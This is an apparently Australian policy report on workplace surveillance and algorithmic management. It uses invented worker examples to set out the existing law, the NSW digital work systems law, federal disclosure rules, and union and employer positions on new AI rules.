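*Drawing the Line* recommends amending the Fair Work Act so that all workplace monitoring must be "fair and reasonable". Workers could take complaints to the Fair Work Commission, and awards and enterprise agreements could add detailed rules for particular kinds of work. Regulators would publish guidance. According to EconoTimes' *Australian Institute Urges Legal Fairness Test for Workplace Surveillance* (2026), a minister could also ban products that posed an unacceptable risk to workers' rights, after consulting the public and hearing from regulators.

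The phrase comes from a change to the Privacy Act that the federal government has promised. Under that proposal, apparent consent would not be enough, and the relevant considerations would include whether the person would reasonably expect the collection, the sensitivity and amount of the information, whether the organisation reasonably needs it, the risk of unjustified harm, and whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the benefit.

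In March the institute's preliminary plan was to build on this Privacy Act test. A test in that Act would miss most uses of employee records unless the government also narrowed the exemption. Putting the duty in the Fair Work Act would avoid this problem and send complaints to a tribunal that already deals with workplaces.

Under the test, Mina's bank would have to justify monitoring her, not just announce it as it does now. It could probably justify logging her activity to detect an intruder using her account, if it kept the data briefly and used it for nothing else. Counting her keystrokes to rank her against colleagues would be hard to defend, because the bank could instead look at how many customers she had helped and whether they had complained.

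Employers can comply with a notice rule by following a checklist. Applying a "fair and reasonable" test requires judgement, and its meaning may stay uncertain until the Commission has decided some cases, although guidance and awards would reduce the uncertainty. But the notice rule is clear largely because it requires so little of employers, and 14 days' warning doesn't help someone who needs the job and can't refuse the monitoring.

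Victoria may regulate workplace surveillance before the federal government does. The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into workplace surveillance* (2025) found the law inadequate in most of Australia, including Victoria, and concluded that the Fair Work Act left the state free to regulate surveillance. In July 2026 the state Labor government proposed limits on when employers may monitor workers, more openness and consultation, and human review of significant automated decisions that use surveillance data. Employers could collect biometric data only if nothing less intrusive would work, and could not use it to infer emotions.

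Australian Business Lawyers & Advisors' *AI and workplace surveillance* describes these proposals as a commitment for the state election on 28 November 2026, with no bill or draft yet released. They would become law only if Labor returns to office and Parliament passes the legislation.

### Workers' output as training material

The ACTU complains that employers use people's work to train AI without proper consent, but under copyright law the employer normally owns the copyright in whatever employees write, draw or code as part of their job. A bank can therefore train its voice assistant on every letter an employee has written to a customer, or license those letters to a developer, without asking the employee.

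Contracts can change this. Independent contractors usually own what they make unless they have agreed otherwise, employed newspaper and magazine journalists keep a few rights, and many universities let academics keep the copyright in their scholarly work. An AI company that copies material from the internet may need permission from the copyright owner, who is often an employer or publisher. The committee favoured payment for creators in its letter to the Prime Minister, but if Australia made AI companies pay for training material, an employee who wrote some of it might receive nothing.

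Recordings of Mina's calls are also her personal information, whoever owns them, because they capture her voice and manner. If the bank uses the calls to assess her work, the employee records exemption probably applies. If it gives them to a developer to build a product for other companies, the exemption is less likely to apply, because that use is much less connected with her employment, and it doesn't cover the developer. Even then, the bank may not need her consent, because the Privacy Act allows some related uses that a person would reasonably expect and doesn't apply to data that no longer identifies anyone. The New South Wales surveillance law also lets an employer use monitoring records for its legitimate business activities, which could include building software.

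Farthing and colleagues say that both employers and technology companies train AI models on monitoring data, but do not say how often. Much of this use is probably lawful, so the ACTU's complaint is stronger as a case for changing the law than as an accusation that employers are breaking it.

The House committee recommended going further than requiring workers' consent. HR Leader reports that the committee wanted to ban high-risk uses of workers' data, including disclosure to technology developers, and to prohibit the sale of workers' personal data to third parties. A ban on disclosure would protect Mina even if she had consented. The ban would need careful wording, because an employer also discloses data to a developer when it uses another company's payroll software.

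Requiring individual consent could achieve very little, because an employer could put a consent clause in every new contract and few applicants would turn down a job over it. The institute makes the same objection to consent as a basis for surveillance. Collective consent, through the implementation agreements the ACTU has proposed, would be harder for an employer to obtain by default. A union could refuse to let the bank train AI on its members' calls, or ask for job guarantees or a share of the savings in return.

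## What protects workers when software makes decisions about them?

A private-sector employee in Australia has no general right to be told that software scored her, to have the score explained, or to have a person reconsider it. She has to rely on unfair dismissal, discrimination and safety laws written with human managers in mind. New South Wales has passed a law about software that allocates work, but its main parts had not taken effect by late July 2026. Federal disclosure rules begin on 10 December and mostly help job applicants.

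### From data to decision

Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, roster, allocate work to, assess or discipline workers. The software turns records into a score or prediction, and a manager or the software itself then acts on it.

| | Data | Score or prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | CVs, test answers, recorded interviews | How well each applicant matches the job | Who gets an interview |
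| Rostering | Past sales, bookings, staff availability | How many people each hour needs | Who works, when and for how long |
| Pace of work | Scanner times, vehicle locations | Time taken compared with a standard time | The next task and its deadline |
| Discipline | The same records, plus errors and absences | Whether someone has fallen below a target | An alert, a warning or a dismissal |

Rosa, an invented example, is 56 and has arthritis in one shoulder. She has spent four years collecting orders in a supermarket company's warehouse in Sydney. Her scanner records when she picks up each item, and the software has a standard time for every task. On Tuesday she finished tasks with standard times totalling 369 minutes in 450 minutes of work, so her score was 82 per cent, below the company's threshold of 90. The software alerted her supervisor and attached a draft warning, which he signed.

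The score can mislead even if every scan is accurate. If Rosa spent 40 of those minutes waiting for a forklift to clear an aisle, she did 369 minutes' worth of tasks in 410 minutes, which is 90 per cent and meets the target. The threshold is also a choice about how hard people should work, and accurate data can't show that 90 per cent is fairer than 80.

The supervisor's signature may add little protection. Wood reports in *Australia flying blind on workplace AI, new report warns* that a John Curtin Research Centre study, backed by the shop workers' union, recommends that the law require human oversight of AI-driven decisions at work. That would help Rosa only if her supervisor had the time to check what happened on Tuesday and the authority to overrule the software. A supervisor with 40 alerts to clear before lunch may approve them all without checking.

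### Why the worker may get no explanation

Sugue reports that Donnelly complained to the committee about "opaque decision-making". That could mean any of three problems, and they need different solutions.

Workers may not know that software was involved in a decision about them. A rejected applicant gets the same email whether a person or a program read the CV. Requiring employers to disclose their use of software would fix this.

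The employer may know how the software works but refuse to explain it. It may worry that staff will game the system, or its contract with the supplier may require it to keep the formula secret. Rosa's score is a simple division that her employer could explain on one page, and a right to reasons would require it to do so.

Sometimes nobody may be able to explain a decision. A hiring model trained on thousands of past applications can combine so many small clues that even its developer can't give a reliable reason for one rejection. A chatbot asked to rank applicants will give reasons, but they may not be what produced the ranking. A right to an explanation does little in these cases. Testing the system's results would be more useful, for example by checking whether it rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones.

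### Evidence on use and harm

Nobody has a reliable count of how many Australian workers are managed this way. In the Responsible AI Index 2024, 62 per cent of organisations reported moderate or extensive use of AI in recruitment. But the respondents were executives responsible for AI, who mostly work at organisations that use it, so the figure for all employers is probably lower.

The best-documented Australian failure of automated hiring was at Services Australia, the government agency that runs Centrelink. In a large recruitment round, it assessed staff seeking promotion with psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers. The Merit Protection Commissioner, who reviews promotions in the federal public service, overturned 11 of the resulting decisions in 2021–22 and warned that automated selection did not always find the best person for the job. Applicants to private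 companies have no equivalent independent official to appeal to.

Natalie Sheard, a legal researcher at the University of Melbourne, interviewed 23 people about the use of AI in Australian recruitment for a paper published in 2025. She warned that video interview systems could disadvantage people with accents or disabilities. One supplier's transcription software got fewer than 10 per cent of words wrong for American English speakers, but between 12 and 22 per cent for some non-native speakers. An applicant could therefore get a low score because the software transcribed her answer incorrectly. Sheard's 23 interviews can show how employers use such systems, but not how many applicants lose jobs as a result.

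Experiments can measure bias more directly. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington took more than 550 real CVs, changed only the names, and had three AI models match them with job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests and women's names in 11 per cent. The study used names chosen for an American population and models that were not finished hiring products, so Australian employers' systems could be more or less biased.

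Software can also be fairer than the people it assists. Mallory Avery and Andreas Leibbrandt of Monash University, with Joseph Vecci, ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Women were more likely to finish an application when they knew AI would assess it. Human evaluators scored women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators could see the AI's scores. So banning AI from hiring could leave some applicants worse off. An employer needs to know how its own system treats different groups, because few rejected applicants could find that out themselves.

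Most of the evidence on the pace of work and discipline comes from unions. The Woolworths strike and the distribution centre that timed toilet breaks suggest how much harm a scoring system can do, but they don't show whether such systems are common in warehouses.

### Rosa's options under existing law

#### Unfair dismissal

Rosa can't claim unfair dismissal while she has only a warning. She can raise a dispute under her award, but under the usual award clause the Fair Work Commission can impose an outcome only if both sides agree to let it.

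If Rosa gets two more low scores and the company dismisses her, she must persuade the Commission that the dismissal was unfair. The Commission will consider whether the company had a valid reason, told her what it was, let her respond, and had warned her about her performance. In practice the company has to prove the facts it relies on. Rosa can ask the Commission to order the company to produce her scan records, the standard times and any record of the blocked aisle. If the company can't explain how the software reached her score, it will struggle to show that the score was a valid reason to dismiss her.

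In the closest Australian case, Deliveroo dropped food delivery rider Diego Franco by email in 2020 because its data showed he was slower than other riders. A commissioner found this unfair in 2021, partly because Deliveroo had not told Franco how fast he had to be. Deliveroo won its appeal in 2022, but only because Franco was a contractor and so couldn't claim unfair dismissal. Since February 2025, many gig workers have been able to challenge an unfair removal from a platform, under a code that gives them a chance to put their side to a person.

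#### Discrimination

Rosa's arthritis counts as a disability, so she may be able to challenge the warning as indirect discrimination without waiting for a dismissal. Indirect discrimination means applying the same requirement to everyone when it disadvantages people with a particular characteristic and isn't reasonable. She must show that her shoulder stops her from meeting the target and that the target disadvantages people with her disability, but not that anyone meant to discriminate. The company must then prove that the target is reasonable. It may also have to make adjustments, such as giving her orders from lower shelves.

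She would complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which investigates complaints and tries to settle them but can't impose a result. If that fails, she can go to a federal court, which can order the company to disclose records. A comparison of scores across the warehouse would help her most, and only the company has it.

The Fair Work Act also bans employers from punishing workers because of a disability, and the employer must prove that its reason was lawful. Rosa's supervisor could probably do so by saying that he looked only at the score and knew nothing about her shoulder. Because the ban depends on the manager's motives, it doesn't work well when the manager has left the judgement to software.

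Discrimination law also covers job applicants, who can't use unfair dismissal law. But an applicant who gets a one-line rejection may not know they were scored, and doesn't know how the other applicants scored.

#### Work health and safety

Safety law applies whether or not Rosa loses her job. It covers strain on her shoulder and psychological harm from an unmanageable workload, but she can't sue her employer for breaching it. SafeWork NSW, the state's regulator, usually decides whether to prosecute, and it would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had failed to do what was reasonably practicable.

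A quicker way is through a health and safety representative, a colleague the workers elect. The company must give the representative information it holds about hazards, and a trained representative can issue a notice requiring the company to fix a breach. The company must also consult workers when it proposes a change that could affect their safety, whereas awards require consultation only once it has made a "definite decision". Rosa and her colleagues might get the target lowered this way, but it wouldn't cancel her warning.

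### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains how the state's new law will apply to cases like Rosa's. A digital work system is "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", a definition broad enough to include ordinary rostering software. The Act makes explicit that a business's general safety duty covers its use of these systems, and adds a specific duty about allocating work.

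Under the new duty in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), a business must ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that allocating work by software doesn't put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the allocation leads to excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or monitoring, or to unlawful discrimination. Rosa's employer would therefore have to consider whether its 90 per cent target was unreasonable. But the law sets no maximum pace, and a company could keep its target if it had considered the question and managed the risk. The law doesn't protect job applicants because they aren't yet workers.

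The NSW Government presented the bill as a response to a state parliamentary committee that reported in 2022 after 53 submissions and seven hearings. Most of the argument has been about the power the bill gives to union officials who hold a safety entry permit. An official who suspects a breach could require the business to provide "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a relevant system, but would have to give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. The 48-hour minimum was a last-minute change, according to OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026*, published on a Victorian union website for safety representatives.

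Business NSW, an employer group, objected in *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026) that unions would get access to "highly sensitive digital systems", including company emails. It wanted to leave inspection to SafeWork's inspectors, and did not want the state to act before the rest of the country. The law firm Lander & Rogers warned that permit holders might need little evidence to suspect a breach, and that a system could contain confidential information that the employer has a legal duty to protect. In *What NSW’s Digital Systems Bill could mean for all Australian businesses*, AHRI, the professional body for human resources staff, lists work hours and rosters among the records that unions could see.

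The objection about access is weaker than it sounds. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* notes that permit holders can already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. They would gain the employer's help, which matters a great deal in practice because an official who is allowed to look at a computer but can't log in or find the settings won't learn much. Existing limits would still apply, including the requirement that the suspicion be reasonable, and the state's Industrial Relations Commission could settle disputes.

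Confidentiality is a better objection. The database that holds Rosa's scores may also hold her colleagues' medical restrictions, which she would have no reason to want an official to browse. Rules could limit an inspection to the relevant records, with names removed where possible.

Leaving the job to government inspectors would avoid some of the conflict, but there are few of them. The law firm Holding Redlich reports that SafeWork NSW has committed to engaging about 20 specialists in psychological hazards, who will also cover digital systems. Business NSW said the law would affect hundreds of thousands of businesses, which works out to at least 10,000 per specialist.

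The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for preparing guidelines and reviewing the law took effect then. SafeWork NSW must consult the public and publish guidelines on inspections at least a month before the inspection power can start. In late July, HSF Kramer's *Is AI raising the bar on your WHS obligations?* still described the changes as "impending".

It's less clear whether the duties on businesses also have to wait for the guidelines. SafeWork NSW expects everything else in the Act to start after them, but the law firm Holding Redlich reads the Act as allowing the government to start the duties sooner. If the firm is right, the government could make businesses examine their targets while the argument over union access continued.

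### Safe Work Australia's guidance and the national review

Safe Work Australia, a national agency, writes the model safety law, which other regulators enforce. It released guidance on AI and digital technologies on 23 July 2026, according to Thomsons' *AI at work*. The guidance creates no new duties. Its main message, as summarised in Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* (2026), is that businesses must manage AI risks like any other safety risk, by eliminating them where reasonably practicable and otherwise reducing them.

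Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026), a four-page fact sheet, lists ways that technology can make work safer or more dangerous. The agency warns that the list isn't complete and that the risks depend on the circumstances, so Rosa's employer couldn't defend its target just because the fact sheet doesn't mention order picking.

Guidance can still affect a prosecution, because what is reasonably practicable depends partly on what a business knew, or should have known, about a hazard. According to OHS Reps' *NEW SAFE WORK AUSTRALIA GUIDANCE*, the guidance forms part of the "state of knowledge" about these risks even in Victoria, which has its own safety act. An employer that ignores it will find it harder to claim, after someone is hurt, that it didn't know about the risks.

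A code of practice would have more force, because a court can treat an approved code as evidence of what a business should have known and done. OHS Reps' *AI AND THE FUTURE OF WORK* reported that the federal *Future of Work* inquiry recommended such a code for AI after recognising that AI systems could create a high risk of extreme micromanagement.

The review of the model laws, released on 19 October 2026, is further from changing anything. According to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), it calls for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies that would address surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control. It also recommends stronger representation and consultation rights. A strategy would not bind employers, and even if ministers agreed to amend the model law, each state and territory would have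 to change its own act before any employer there, including Rosa's, had a new duty.

In the same release, the ACTU argued that unions should be able to step in when a regulator won't prosecute. In its submission to the review, the ACTU (2026) had asked for stronger rights for unions and safety representatives, whom it described as central to making the law work. Safe Work Australia reported from the consultation that businesses instead asked for simple, industry-based laws, and that people were increasingly concerned about differences between states. The New South Wales law is one of those differences, and the state's minister must review it if the model laws come to cover the same subject.

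### The disclosure rules that start on 10 December

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include some information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. The federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), explains the rule in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The rule applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The program must use personal information about an individual, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

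The rule can still apply when a person is involved in the decision. If a program's score is a key factor in what a manager decides, the organisation must disclose it. The rule doesn't cover a spreadsheet that only works out someone's age from a date of birth.

The rule covers job applicants, who fall outside the employee records exemption. One of the OAIC's examples is an organisation that buys an AI system to screen and rank applications. The OAIC was less sure about advertising, and asked for views on a hypothetical case in which a job site shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men. A qualified woman never sees the ad, so she would not know to check the employer's privacy policy.

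Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* describes a dispute over how widely the rule should apply. The Law Council of Australia wanted it to cover any system that has a real influence on a decision, even if a person signs off. The Business Council of Australia wanted a narrower focus on decisions with "direct and material consequences", but it listed employment among them, so even its reading should cover most hiring software. The OAIC planned to issue guidance in September, but this doesn't bind the courts.

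Current employees of private companies will probably get much less. In another of the OAIC's examples, an employer has staff use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments that determine promotions. That example would clearly apply to federal agencies, which the employee records exemption doesn't protect, but a private employer could argue that it is exempt. Bird & Bird's *How far does the employee records exemption in the Privacy Act reach?* describes a 2024 ruling that read the exemption narrowly, requiring "an absolute, exact or precise connection" to the employment relationship. A manager's email disclosing an employee's information failed that test. But scoring Rosa's work to manage her is about as directly connected to her employment relationship as anything could be.

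If a labour-hire agency employed her, the supermarket company would have to disclose the scoring, because the exemption doesn't cover a business's records about labour-hire workers, as the legal service Sprintlaw explains.

Even people covered by the rule will learn little from it. The privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it helps a person make. An applicant might read that a company uses software to rank candidates from their CVs and test answers, but she wouldn't learn her score or whether the software had rejected her. The OAIC acknowledges that the rule gives people no right to be notified, to request information or to contest the decision. Western Australia's public-sector privacy law has gone further since 1 July 2026, requiring the bodies it covers to notify people of significant automated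 decisions, explain on request how the system works, and let them ask for a person to intervene.

### Why public-sector unions cite robodebt

Under Robodebt, the unlawful debt scheme that the CPSU raised with the committee, Centrelink took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, their average was $1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore treated them as having hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and Centrelink demanded money back unless they could prove otherwise.

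The scheme ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to refund $721 million, and in 2023 a royal commission found the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, had warned senior managers in 2017 that the debts were wrong. The calculation was easy to explain, and staff explained what was wrong with it, but those in charge kept using it. For the CPSU, then, an explanation isn't enough unless staff can also stop a faulty system.

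Federal agencies still disclose little about their automated decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17 per cent disclosed their use of automated decisions in the information they must publish under freedom of information law. For 74 per cent, the OAIC couldn't establish whether they used automated decisions.

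## Does Australia need new enforceable rules for AI at work?

Two of the unions' proposals would fill gaps that better guidance can't. Under the usual award clause, an employer may decide to introduce AI before consulting anyone. Private-sector employees also have no general right to have a person reconsider an automated decision. The unions' other two proposals, compulsory agreements on AI and a regulator for its use at work, are more ambitious and much less developed.

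### How the proposals would work

| Proposal | When it would apply | Who would settle a dispute | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI implementation agreement | An employer wants to introduce new AI | Not specified | Loss of government contracts and research incentives |
| Consultation before a decision | An employer is considering a change | Fair Work Commission | Court penalties, and a weaker defence against unfair dismissal claims |
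| Human review | A worker challenges a decision | The employer, then an outside body | Not specified |
| Workplace AI regulator | Someone complains, or an inspector visits | The regulator, then probably a court | Not specified |

#### AI implementation agreements

The ACTU announced this idea in July 2025, shortly before a government roundtable on economic reform. Mina's bank would have to reach such an agreement with its staff before switching on its voice assistant. The agreement might, for example, let the assistant take night calls if the bank retrained the 40 staff and promised not to dismiss any of them for two years.

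Joseph Mitchell, the ACTU's assistant secretary, said that a company without an agreement should not be eligible for government contracts or research incentives. That would be a severe penalty for a consulting firm that works mainly for the government but would have little effect on a fast-food chain.

The ACTU didn't explain what would happen if the two sides couldn't agree, and the proposal's effect depends on that. If the bank could go ahead anyway, its staff would have gained only a right to be consulted. If it had to abandon the assistant, the staff would have a veto. The decision could also go to a tribunal.

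Since 1972, employers in Germany have needed the consent of their works council, a body that employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company couldn't see what they did there.

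Australia has no general system of works councils, so an Australian law would have to specify who negotiates for staff at a workplace without a union.

#### Consultation before a decision

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy from its national congress, the ACTU called for a new system in which employers consult workers before making final decisions. It also wanted consultation on the "potential use" of AI. Taken literally, that would include even a manager's short trial of a chatbot.

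The existing rule on rosters is a more practical starting point, because it applies once an employer "proposes" a change. Employer groups say it would be unclear when a plan counted as a proposal, but employers already have to make that judgement about rosters. Software plans develop more gradually than roster changes, so a law could name the step that counts as a proposal, such as asking suppliers for bids or sending a business case to the board.

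Disputes would go to the Fair Work Commission. The ACTU wants the Commission's power to arbitrate them to be "clear and unequivocal". At present, it can usually arbitrate only if both sides agree. The existing penalties for breaching an award would apply.

#### Human review

The same policy would let workers seek internal and external review of any decision that affects them, whether or not software helped make it. They could also find out how, why and by whom the decision was made. Rosa, the warehouse worker with the low score, would first ask the supermarket company to reconsider her warning. If it refused, she could go to an outside body, presumably the Commission. The ACTU hasn't proposed a penalty, but the obvious remedy would be to cancel the warning.

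The right would be of little use unless the reviewer could look into the blocked aisle and question the target, rather than just confirm the score. A large retailer's software may make thousands of rostering decisions a week, so a workable law would probably cover only serious decisions, such as rejecting an applicant or disciplining or dismissing a worker.

#### A workplace AI regulator

Rights to consultation and review help only when a worker or union uses them. A regulator could inspect a warehouse that nobody had complained about, which matters most for workers who don't know software is scoring them. Donnelly asked for a regulator with enforcement powers, but the testimony Sugue reports doesn't include a scale of penalties or a way to appeal.

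The Fair Work Ombudsman already investigates breaches of workplace law, so Parliament could give it the new duties, and some staff who can examine software, without creating a new agency.

### What earlier committees recommended

The joint committee was the third parliamentary committee to consider AI at work since 2024. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

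The Senate committee supported binding rules in its final report that November. It recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, according to FST's *FSU backs Senate Committee's key AI enforcement recommendations*. The Nightly's *Unions call for worker centric AI laws* reports that the committee also wanted the definition of high-risk AI to clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work. Under that definition, hiring software could face the same obligations as software that helps diagnose patients.

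The ACTU's *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* (2024) praised the committee for recommending that AI rules be modelled on safety law. Employers would have a positive duty to identify and reduce the risks of AI before anyone got hurt, and workers would have a right to be consulted.

According to the Parliament of Australia, the House of Representatives committee urged the government in February 2025 to adopt the guardrails and to review the Fair Work Act so that it covers decisions made with AI and keeps employers liable for them. The committee's Labor majority also wanted employers to consult workers "before, during, and after" introducing new technology. The Minerals Council of Australia, which represents mining companies, quotes and attacks this recommendation in *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025).

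### The National AI Plan and the Productivity Commission

In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government then moved away from mandatory economy-wide guardrails and chose to rely on Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, welcomed the plan's "clear direction" in the council's *National AI Plan an important step forward*.

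Eight days later, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, sent the Treasurer similar advice in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It recommended that each agency first ask how people use AI and how much risk this adds compared with doing the same thing without it. The agency should then check whether existing law deals with the added risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. If it doesn't, the government should amend that law. The government should write a law specifically about AI only as a last resort, when it can't adapt existing law enough and a rule covering all technology wouldn't work. The Commission classed both the European Union's AI Act and the proposed guardrails as AI-specific rules.

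It expects AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty, and fears that burdensome rules would reduce the gain. Its main evidence is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Studies it cites found that European firms cut data storage by 26 per cent relative to American firms, technology venture investments fell by 24 per cent, and half as many new apps entered the market. It concedes that most of this evidence is short-term. The GDPR also applies to almost every business that handles personal data, so its costs are a poor guide to the cost to a bank of talking to 40 call centre staff a few weeks earlier.

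A requirement for earlier consultation fits the Productivity Commission's approach quite well, because it would amend an existing law and could cover all new technology without mentioning AI. Implementation agreements backed by a national AI act would not fit. The Commission noted that unions and employers disagree about whether the consultation rules are adequate for AI, but it didn't decide who was right. It was open to some new duties, and recommended a "fair and reasonable" test for privacy law, which is the model for the proposed test for workplace monitoring.

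In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) replied to the House committee that existing workplace laws covered the issues the committee had raised. It also accepted that more analysis was needed to ensure the protections worked in practice, and said the employment department was examining workplace laws for that purpose. In the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release* (2026), an official commented that the department intended to share the analysis, but that the minister or the government would ultimately decide. The Productivity Commission had recommended that the government publish such reviews as soon as possible.

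The government's April response to the Senate committee was no more definite, grouping the recommendations by theme rather than accepting or rejecting each one. It cited a Jobs and Skills Australia analysis that found only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation, and that the biggest effects on employment were at least a decade away. That analysis assumed the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The models employers can buy now are far more capable, so the analysis is a weak reason to delay new rules.

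The government was also considering a right to request meaningful information about how substantially automated decisions are made. But this was part of its work on government services, so the right might never apply to a private warehouse like Rosa's.

### The employers' objections and the unions' replies

Employers' most basic objection is that Australia already has enough workplace law. Andrew McKellar, chief executive of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI), called the House committee's recommendations "unbalanced and impractical", according to CCIWA's *Concerns about overly restrictive AI regulations in 'Future of Work' report*. In ACS's *Employers push back against AI workplace rules*, he said businesses were "already grappling with complex new industrial relations laws" and didn't need more.

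The unions reply that consultation under those laws often comes too late or means little. The House committee heard that an insurer couldn't tell union members what data its changes were based on, because it didn't understand how its own AI had informed those changes. Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges* also recounts evidence from Steven McGibbony, a union official at the Bureau of Meteorology, that consultation was often ineffective and tokenistic. Another complaint was that employers had "consul-told" workers. Better enforcement might fix some of these cases, but it wouldn't make consultation happen earlier.

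The second objection is that unions would gain a veto. Black warned of this after the House report, according to HCAMag's *Business groups unhappy with 'Future of Work' recommendations*. The MCA argued that any business would need permission from the relevant unions to adopt new technology. A requirement to consult does not give unions a veto, because the employer must listen first but still makes the decision.

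The criticism that unions would gain a veto is fairer when applied to implementation agreements, at least until the ACTU explains who would break a deadlock. The ACTU congress asked for a right to reject AI completely, but only in fields where its use would be inappropriate or too risky, such as medical decision-making. Mitchell responds that good employers already consult properly, and that the agreements would protect them by making their competitors behave responsibly too. This explains why some employers might accept the agreements, but not what would happen if one refused. The employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, has since ruled out a union veto over new technology.

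Employers also fear delay. The MCA said unions could repeatedly challenge a proposal at the Fair Work Commission by arguing that the consultation had been inadequate. It pointed out that in the 1984 test case the ACTU had asked for consultation before decisions were made, and the tribunal had rejected the idea as impractical. That precedent is somewhat weaker now that the Commission has expressed sympathy for the unions' view.

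Delay does cost money. If Mina's bank had to wait six more weeks to replace the 40 staff, it would pay $384,000 in wages it had hoped to save, although it wouldn't be paying for the voice assistant in the meantime. A six-month dispute would cost about $1.7 million in wages. A law could limit the delay by setting a deadline for consultation that only the Commission could extend. Consulting first can also prevent expensive mistakes, such as the one the Commonwealth Bank made with its voice bot.

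Another argument is that new rules would discourage investment and cost jobs. The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group), a national employer organisation, responded to the proposed agreements by saying "you can't regulate a job into existence", according to HCAMag's *Ai Group critical of union push for AI agreements*. In a joint statement published by Ai Group, four national employer bodies rejected Jobs and Skills Australia's recommendations that the government steer the country's AI transition, saying this would add bureaucracy and undermine technology adoption. Black (2026) warned in *The AI opportunity Australia needs to take* that the wrong settings would push investment and jobs away without stopping AI.

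Black's warning applies best to businesses that can choose which country they operate in. An AI company can build its data centre elsewhere, and Qantas is already sending office work to India. But a supermarket company can't stock its Sydney stores from a warehouse in Singapore. For employers like that, it matters more whether new rules would slow their adoption of AI.

Mitchell argued that rules would help, because workers "will be all in" if they know AI won't cost them their jobs. Ai Group is right that a guarantee can't preserve a job for long if there is no work to do. But the unions also want retraining, which could prepare people for available jobs.

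The employers' own evidence partly supports Mitchell. In its submission to the Senate inquiry, ACCI cited an estimate by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that AI could fully automate only 2.3 per cent of jobs worldwide but boost 13 per cent (Parliament of Australia, *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*). If AI mostly helps people do their existing jobs, promising not to replace them should cost most employers very little. But the estimate is out of date. If AI can now automate many more jobs, a promise of job security would be expensive for employers and more valuable to workers.

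Small businesses have the best case for an exemption. The Productivity Commission reports that in early 2025, 82 per cent of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33 per cent of those with up to four. The Queenslander's *Business lobby looks beyond the hype and risks of AI* (2026) reports that many owners wanted to know how AI could help them innovate and increase their income, a more basic concern than union vetoes. A café with four staff has no human resources department to negotiate an implementation agreement. Parliament could exempt businesses with fewer than 15 employees, as it usually does for redundancy pay.

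### Does involving workers slow adoption?

In *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries*, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) accused the Productivity Commission of ignoring research showing that AI worked best when employers consulted workers and designed its introduction with them. The Australian Government took a similar view of consultation in its March response, citing case studies by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

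Those researchers examined nearly 100 cases of AI in manufacturing and finance across eight countries, and interviewees often said consultation had helped a project succeed. The way cases were selected makes that result more likely, because a project abandoned during consultation would be less likely to become a case study of AI implementation.

The OECD also surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in the same two industries across seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. That could be because consultation led to better systems, or because employers who consult are better employers in other ways.

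In a study of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that those with works councils or similar bodies were more likely to use robots and AI tools for data analysis, even after allowing for differences such as size. This doesn't prove that representation caused the adoption, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that worker representatives generally block technology.

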